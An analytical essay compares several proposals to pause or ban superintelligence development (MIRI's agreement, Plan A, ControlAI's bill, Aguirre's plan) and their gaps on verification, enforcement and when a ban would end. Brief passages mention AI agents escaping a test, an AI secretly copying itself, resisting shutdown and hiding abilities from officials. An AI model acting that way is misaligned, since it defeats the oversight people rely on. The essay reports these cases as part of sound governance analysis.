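MIRI's agreement is supposed to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest what that might require: researchers with a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's aims match human ones), a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a carefully run project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and governments might add conditions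 about unemployment or the concentration of power.

In a forum discussion of the agreement, one of Plan A's authors said it was reasonable to describe MIRI as having no good exit plan. The complaint was that the agreement does little to hasten the end of the ban, because it would slow safety research on current kinds of AI. Plan A's team would let AI become more capable for as long as people can contain it, so that researchers can study stronger systems and use them as assistants.

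A defender of the agreement answered that its governing body could change the rules whenever developers produced credible evidence of safety, and that the people in charge by then would know far more than anyone drafting conditions now. The defender added that scientists who needed more computing power in the meantime could ask for it. The Plan A author replied that once the body began approving development, the world would be back in something like Plan A. The defender did not really dispute this and had trouble seeing why the two camps thought they disagreed so much.

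They also disagreed about what would happen when the ban ended. After a 30-year pause, companies might rush through the most dangerous stage of development. MIRI's agreement lets factories keep making chips under supervision. If the world's stock grew by 30% a year, developers would have about 190 times as much computing power after 20 years. The defender replied that a body able to hold a ban for decades could also lift it slowly. That is true if the ban is ended deliberately, but not if it collapses.

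Much of the argument therefore depends on how long an agreement would last. One of Plan A's authors estimated, with wide uncertainty, a 35 to 40% chance that a pause or slowdown would dissolve or lose most of its effect within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 13 to 18% chance of surviving intact for the 20 years in ControlAI's plan. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the risk might fall as governments got used to the arrangement. Another post from the team, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, describes a deal's breakdown as a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects.

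Plan A has a schedule because, according to Astral Codex Ten, a deal between rivals who do not trust each other becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible while people wait for safe AI. In the story, once everyone is very confident around 2040 that the AIs doing the safety research are aligned, people give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected politicians still make policy, but nobody can break the deal, and superintelligence can wait until 2100 if necessary.

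Many voters would find that exit more alarming than a long ban. It also has practical gaps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that the project explains how each government could see what the other's chips were doing but gives no procedure for them to decide what to allow. MIRI's agreement has a council for this, but no path towards lifting the ban.

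Plan A also runs a greater risk of a sudden jump if the deal fails, because companies would build huge amounts of computing power while it lasted. The team would guard against this by putting data centres where a rival could destroy them. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes ways this safeguard could fail. A country planning to defect could secretly disable the shutdown switches or fly in troops to defend its data centres. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of China but not of the United States, so the Americans would have to trust China to destroy them.

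Supporters of a complete shutdown add that Plan A requires officials to make fine judgements about safety year after year, whereas under a ban they would say no until there is a strong consensus. One supporter pointed to human cloning as a technology that governments have held back this way.

### Whether to start with something smaller

Incrementalists think campaigners should put their effort into measures that can pass now. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". A forum critic of ControlAI similarly said of Britain that nobody yet knows whether demanding a moratorium does more good than winning more money for the AI Security Institute and better tests. A modest law starts to help as soon as it takes effect, even if a ban has yet to pass.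 Enforcing a ban later would also require inspectors and testers.

Modest measures can appeal to people who do not expect superintelligence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted an argument from people who see AI as a normal technology. According to that argument, transparency helps whichever side turns out to be right, but restricting who may have powerful AI would do harm if superintelligence never came, because it would concentrate power in a few companies.

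Scholefield and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is the weak point, because nobody yet knows how to design tests that can certify a model as safe.

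Some people would rather wait and pause later. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that if developers passed that point, limits on training would no longer be enough. During the wait, chips would spread and governments might build secret facilities. These are good reasons not to wait, but they don't justify rejecting a smaller law in the meantime, and MIRI's own staged path begins with small measures.

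A participant in MIRI's discussions who doesn't work there described a division of labour in which MIRI says publicly what it thinks would reliably work, and other people bargain for the best available compromise. That compromise is more likely to matter if politicians have heard the full proposal. Incrementalists can answer that the full proposal may also frighten politicians off the compromise, and neither side has much evidence about which effect is larger.

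After more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development, Thomas Larsen and others from the Plan A team published a short proposal that could be pursued alongside their longer plan. It would first have companies disclose how they divide up their computing power, in a form that others could verify, and then have them change how they use it. It would not require a treaty with China.

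### Which replies each role allows

An author who wants a plan enacted has to answer all of these objections, because a government that adopted the plan would face them all. The author of a worked example can set some aside, and the organiser of a bare demand can set aside nearly all of them.

| Objection | Blueprint | Worked example | Bare demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government will agree | Must show a route to enough votes or signatures | May assume that leaders want a ban | May reply that it exists to change their minds |
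| A national ban moves the work abroad | Must show what the first country gains | May start from a coalition | May call on every country at once |
| Developers will get round the rules | Must have rules that officials can enforce | Must show that the design would work | May leave the design to others |
| The cost is too high | Must win over the people who would pay it | Must state the cost honestly | May say only that the danger is worse |
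| The ban has no safe end | Must say who can lift it and how | Must show that it could end safely | May name a condition |

By this standard, MIRI's reply about political will is fair, since it said from the start that the will did not exist. But MIRI can't assume that the ban on research would work, because that is a claim about the plan's design. The unfinished rules on research are therefore a more serious problem for MIRI than Trump's statements about China.

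ControlAI has a route for winning over lawmakers and a bill for them to pass, but its plan fails without Washington and Beijing, so it must also explain how to get them to agree. One answer is to start with national laws, but that depends on an American government following suit.

The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence can fairly reply that they are trying to change what is feasible. ControlAI uses a similar argument when it rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Campaigners can change how senators vote, and perhaps how much money goes into safety research, but not how much computation a dangerous AI needs, so this reply does not answer technical objections.

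### When a plan changes role under criticism

The gap between these standards could tempt a campaigner to tell supporters that a plan would work, tell a critic who finds a flaw that it was only an illustration, and then go back to promoting it. Revising a plan is not a sign of this, since good authors correct their mistakes. A better test is whether they said beforehand what would make them revise it.

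MIRI does well on most of this test. Scher and colleagues called their numbers guesses before anyone criticized them. On their announcement page, they invited people to help improve the agreement and promised further posts on objections. At least two have appeared, one on the compute thresholds and one on countries that stay outside the agreement. MIRI's second draft added the new council, the staged path and a list of permitted research methods. It also called the text an agreement instead of a treaty, a change that one author described as mostly rhetorical. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still called the agreement an example.

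MIRI has been slower to revisit the condition it stated most clearly, that limits on training are enough only while existing models cannot do much of the work of AI research. When a conference published the report in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still said in the abstract that the plan would be sufficient "if implemented today". Conferences often publish papers months after they are finished, which may explain the wording. But eight months had passed since the claim was first made, and readers could not tell whether it had been checked again.

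The Plan A team partly passes this test. Kokotajlo has said what might make him prefer a shutdown, so critics have something specific to dispute, and readers' feedback changed his mind about the order of the plan's first steps.

The team responded less well to Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy and complained that Plan A fixed too much in advance and left too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team accused him of seriously misrepresenting the plan. Two days later it decided that its tone had been unhelpfully combative, softened the text and removed two items from its list of his false claims. It stood by its views and did not change the plan. In the same response it named three other critics whose objections it considered constructive, including Richard Ngo.

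ControlAI has revised its plan without saying beforehand what would make it do so. In June 2025 Apart Research ran a hackathon on ControlAI's policies. In one entry, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, Gideon Daniel Giftson T looked for weaknesses in each of the plan's six policies. He reported vague definitions, technically unsound rules about AI abilities and too few incentives for states to sign. ControlAI's British bill has since offered a definition of superintelligence that a court could use, although nothing shows that this entry prompted it. All of ControlAI's known changes have made the plan more like a law, so ControlAI has not answered criticism by calling the plan a mere illustration.

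Critics can take the same test. One sceptic on Astral Codex Ten promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or if security threats became much worse than those already known. The sceptic's clearest example of such a threat was an AI that disobeyed its developers, broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself to another system. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 fit at least part of that description.

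## What research the plans leave undone

Authors can correct a wrong number or add a missing clause, but some of the problems critics found are questions nobody can answer yet. An author can leave such a question to an official, defer it to a later phase, admit that nobody knows the answer, or not mention it.

### Handing the question to an official

Under ControlAI's draft UK bill, developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in a system's dangerous skills, such as hacking. The draft leaves the home secretary to decide which tests would reveal such an improvement.

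Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary would need, as well as a list of tests, regulations that deal with harmless abilities likely to make a system better at dangerous ones. For example, teaching a model to find mistakes in its users' code might also teach it to break into computers. Somebody would have to find out which abilities carry over, and the answer could change with each new training method.

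The home secretary also couldn't make the regulations until much of this research was finished, because the minister must first give Parliament evidence that the precautions are adequate and that none restricts more than the danger requires. ControlAI does not provide for the possibility that research cannot produce this evidence, in which case an honest minister could not make the regulations at all.

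### Putting it off

*A Narrow Path* leaves the science of measuring intelligence to Phase 2, its final phase. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute in October 2024 that nobody could say whether GPT-4 was as smart as two people or ten mice. Developers know that more computation produces a more capable model, but not at what point it will write code as well as a person or start to persuade people. He said the makers of the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory. He wants the work to begin with simple comparisons, such as how much of a salesperson's job an AI can do.

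Phase 0 already depends on this science, because its ban on unbounded AIs requires developers to know in advance what a system will be unable to do. Miotti thinks this is possible in principle for a general system but says nobody has done it. If regulators insisted on real proof, companies could not build new general chatbots until the Phase 2 science existed, although Miotti says the plan is not about shutting down all AI development. If regulators accepted weaker proof, the ban would stop very little.

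The plan's other safeguard, comparing AI systems with remote workers, works only on systems that already exist. ControlAI's summary and Miotti's interview also leave out what happens after 20 years if the science is still not ready.

### Admitting that nobody knows

Scher and colleagues are the most open about what they do not know. They write that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities, and that their definition of AI may be broad enough to cover a spellchecker. They would like chips that inspectors could monitor remotely, so that owners would not have to gather them at declared sites. A 2024 estimate put such chips two to five years away if they had to resist a competent state cheating in secret. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought the chips were two to five years away.

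It is unclear how many people inspectors would have to watch to enforce the ban on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Governments could interview 5,000 people, but Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and nobody would know which of the millions to interview.

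The most serious unknown is whether inspectors could monitor what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues say it is "unclear" how difficult this would be. Their draft agreement can leave this unresolved only while existing models can do little AI research. Companies now use AI to build their next models, so a government that adopted the draft would probably have to resolve it first.

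### Passing over it

Scher and colleagues do not discuss how either leading power could force an inspection of the other. Their agreement allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites suspected of cheating. A country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council must decide unanimously, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

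Each country would still have its own satellites and spies, and inspectors inside the other's declared data centres. If these pointed to a secret project elsewhere, the agreement would leave the suspicious country to act alone, through sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. An arms control specialist would probably notice this gap quickly, which is a good reason to publish a full text.

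Aguirre's Keep the Future Human has a similar omission. In its *Example implementation of a gate closure*, the American pause may end if other countries refuse to follow, but the example does not specify which countries' refusal would be enough or how long Washington should wait. China's refusal would matter more than that of a country with no leading AI company.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement depends on a scientific consensus, but its single sentence does not specify which scientists count or who would decide that they agree. Sanders and Casar want a new department to supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown. Officials would need a way to tell whether a system had lost an ability or was hiding it, and a one-page summary could not explain how to do that.

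### How four plans leave the same questions

Any government that carried out one of these plans would face the same few questions. The first is which systems are banned, which companies need to know before they build anything and courts need to know before they imprison anyone. The second is how rivals can check on each other, since neither will stop otherwise. The third is how long a limit on computation will work as algorithms improve. The last is what to do about a country that refuses to join, since one superintelligence anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint.

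How a ban would end matters because a ban mainly provides time. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence gives society longer to solve the problems it would bring. The delay helps only if somebody works on those problems. Voters may also be more willing to accept a long ban if they know what would end it.

| Question | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's agreement | Aguirre's essay | ControlAI's UK bill |
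|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to recognise a forbidden system | Put off to Phase 2, with rough tests until then | Declared unsolved, with computation as a substitute | Answered for superintelligence with a cap; handed to regulators for human-level AI | Answered with a legal definition; tests of dangerous skills handed to the home secretary |
| How to verify compliance | Handed to an international commission | Handed to a technical body, with the research declared immature | Answered with controls on chips; counting rules handed to a standards body | Answered at home with inspections; handed to a future treaty abroad |
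| How to treat algorithmic progress | Answered with tests that need the Phase 2 science | Answered with a research ban; its boundaries handed to the technical body | Declared unsolved | Not mentioned, apart from research done by AI |
| How to bring in unwilling states | Answered in outline with shared benefits and sanctions | Answered for most states with trade limits, sanctions and force; assumes that the United States and China are willing | Assumes that the United States and China both decide to stop | Handed to a future treaty |
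| When to lift the ban | Put off for at least 20 years, with no condition | Declared open, with suggestions | Put off to a later worldwide discussion | Not mentioned |

Two of the plans disagree about whether today's chips are adequate for verification. Aguirre writes in Keep the Future Human that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his controls. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get round remote monitoring of today's chips. Both may be right, because Aguirre's first version would apply to companies that face legal penalties, while the estimate of two to five years is for a state determined to cheat.

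### Whether the gaps follow the purpose

The kind of document seems to explain how much a plan delegates at least as well as its purpose does. One would expect people who want a plan enacted to delegate, since a government can finish the work, and people offering a worked example to admit ignorance, since they want others' help. The table partly fits this: ControlAI's bill leaves several of its hardest questions to the home secretary or to a future treaty, and only MIRI's team calls so many of its own answers guesses. But MIRI's treaty also delegates a great deal, because a treaty, like an Act, can create an official and give that official a duty.

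A plan's purpose matters more to whether a gap is excusable. A group that wants its law passed cannot leave out enforcement, and ControlAI's bill has inspectors, penalties and powers to stop work. Putting off the science of measurement is harder to excuse, because ControlAI wants countries to adopt Phase 0 immediately. Scher and colleagues can reasonably admit that they don't know how to monitor the use of finished models. They have less excuse for the veto over inspections, because they chose the voting rules themselves.

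A one-sentence statement need not mention research, even though the ban it proposes would end only after a great deal of it. This vagueness would matter if a legislator copied the sentence into a bill, because a court would have to decide what counts as a consensus.

All four plans are weak on when to lift the ban, whatever their purpose. Of the missing answers, this is probably the one their authors need least, because none of them expects to use it soon and companies would try to show that they had met any precise condition. The gap matters less for a British Act, which Parliament can repeal whenever it likes, than for the treaty that the home secretary would have to seek. ControlAI's list of what that treaty should contain includes inspections, rules for admitting new members and ways to induce other countries to join, but not how the treaty would end.

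### When a gap is defensible

A plan can safely leave a question to somebody else if it names a competent body, sets a deadline and provides a rule that applies if the body fails. Aguirre's scheme for counting computation comes closest to this. The US standards agency, NIST, would write a technical standard, and international bodies would follow. Companies would start reporting well-documented estimates every quarter without waiting for the standard, so regulators would have those estimates even if NIST took years. Later, companies would move to figures that can be confirmed cryptographically.

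MIRI's rule for verifying chip use has no deadline, but it hardly needs one, because owners must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot tell whether they are being used for forbidden work. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must also stop making AI chips. Owners and governments would therefore have a strong reason to pay for better verification methods.

The agreement's emergency rule assigns a technical body to act and sets a deadline, but it is unsafe if the governments deadlock. Suppose researchers found a much more efficient way to train models, and the body's director cut the limit on training to a tenth of its previous level. The cut would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it, so an objection from either would restore the old limit even though the new method still existed. It would be safer to keep the lower limit until both governments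 agreed to raise it.

ControlAI's bill names the home secretary but sets no deadline for the lists. This weakens the home secretary's power to give emergency directions as well as the precautions, because the power applies only to listed skills and cannot be used until the list exists. The minister would also have six months to plan for systems whose listed skills became dangerous, but no deadline for listing the skills.

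Some protection would remain, because trying to build a superintelligence would be a crime from three months after the Act became law. The home secretary could also suspend work that seemed likely to break that law. But prosecutors would lose the presumption that a material improvement in a dangerous skill creates a substantial risk. ControlAI could fix much of this with a six-month deadline and a temporary licence requirement for large training runs.

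A deadline helps only if the body can find an answer in time. Officials can list four skills in six months, but nobody can order scientists to discover by a certain date how to predict what a model will be able to do. For questions like that, the interim rule matters most, and it has to be strict enough to work for decades.

Aguirre's chapter on preventing superintelligence is mostly about chips, caps and liability, but the whole plan depends on at least the United States and China each deciding not to build superintelligence. Only then, he writes, can a treaty assure each that the other is keeping to its decision. He discusses how they would reach that decision mostly in footnotes, so a reader who skips them might think the main difficulty is technical. In one, he suggests that it will take either intense campaigning or a fairly serious disaster caused by AI. In another, he concedes that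 the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

### Who has taken up the work

Barnett and Scher, two of the four authors who wrote MIRI's agreement, had listed many of the unanswered questions six months before it appeared. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sets out about 400, grouped under four possible futures: an international halt, an American national project, light regulation similar to today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They favour the halt and want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, the legal and technical means to stop AI development everywhere.

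Barnett and Scher wrote that plans for an off switch had no concrete goal at the time, so one of their priorities was a detailed design. The agreement is an attempt at one. It does less to answer their other questions, such as how to respond if an AI escapes and how to balance the harm of a false alarm against the risk of acting too late. They also asked which test should show that a model is too dangerous to spread, and gave the example of a model that makes AI research five times faster. Such a test could show when existing models had become too capable for the agreement's limits on training to be enough. They consider buy-in from decision-makers the most difficult hurdle.

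Barnett and Scher warned that they would make progress on only a few of the 400 questions. MIRI has since worked on two that matter to its treaty, in a study of how fast algorithms improve and a post about countries that don't join.

ControlAI has put most of its effort since *A Narrow Path* into campaigning and drafting. The British bill gives a court a way to recognise a superintelligence, but it gives developers no way to tell in advance that they are about to build one. The 2025 hackathon entry preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* looked for weaknesses in the plan and did not try to supply the missing science.

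Aguirre's plan assumes that governments want to stop. He has since published an essay, *Control Inversion*, arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them, which would give governments that believed it a reason to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidelines for counting computation, but Aguirre considers them less precise than his proposal and notes that they leave out some of the computation he would include.

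Some work on algorithmic progress has come from outside these groups. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" built from controls on chips, most of them taken from earlier work by MIRI researchers. One of its eight contributors belongs to PauseAI. The paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit on computation and suggests how the panel could choose the new figure.

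The panel would track models' scores on a broad range of tests. When a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best, the panel could lower the limit. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, for example, the panel might cut the limit to a fifth. The tests would only have to compare one model with another. They would not have to detect danger, which Al Ramiah and colleagues think tests cannot do reliably because nobody knows all the ways a system might fail. The paper leaves open which tests to use and recommends a large safety margin until testing improves.

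This method would work less well once a ban was in force. Scher and colleagues hope that watching medium-sized training runs would keep inspectors somewhat up to date with progress in algorithms. But those runs could use only techniques that the technical body had already approved, so inspectors would learn little about new ones from them. The panel would learn of better algorithms mainly from people who had broken the rules.
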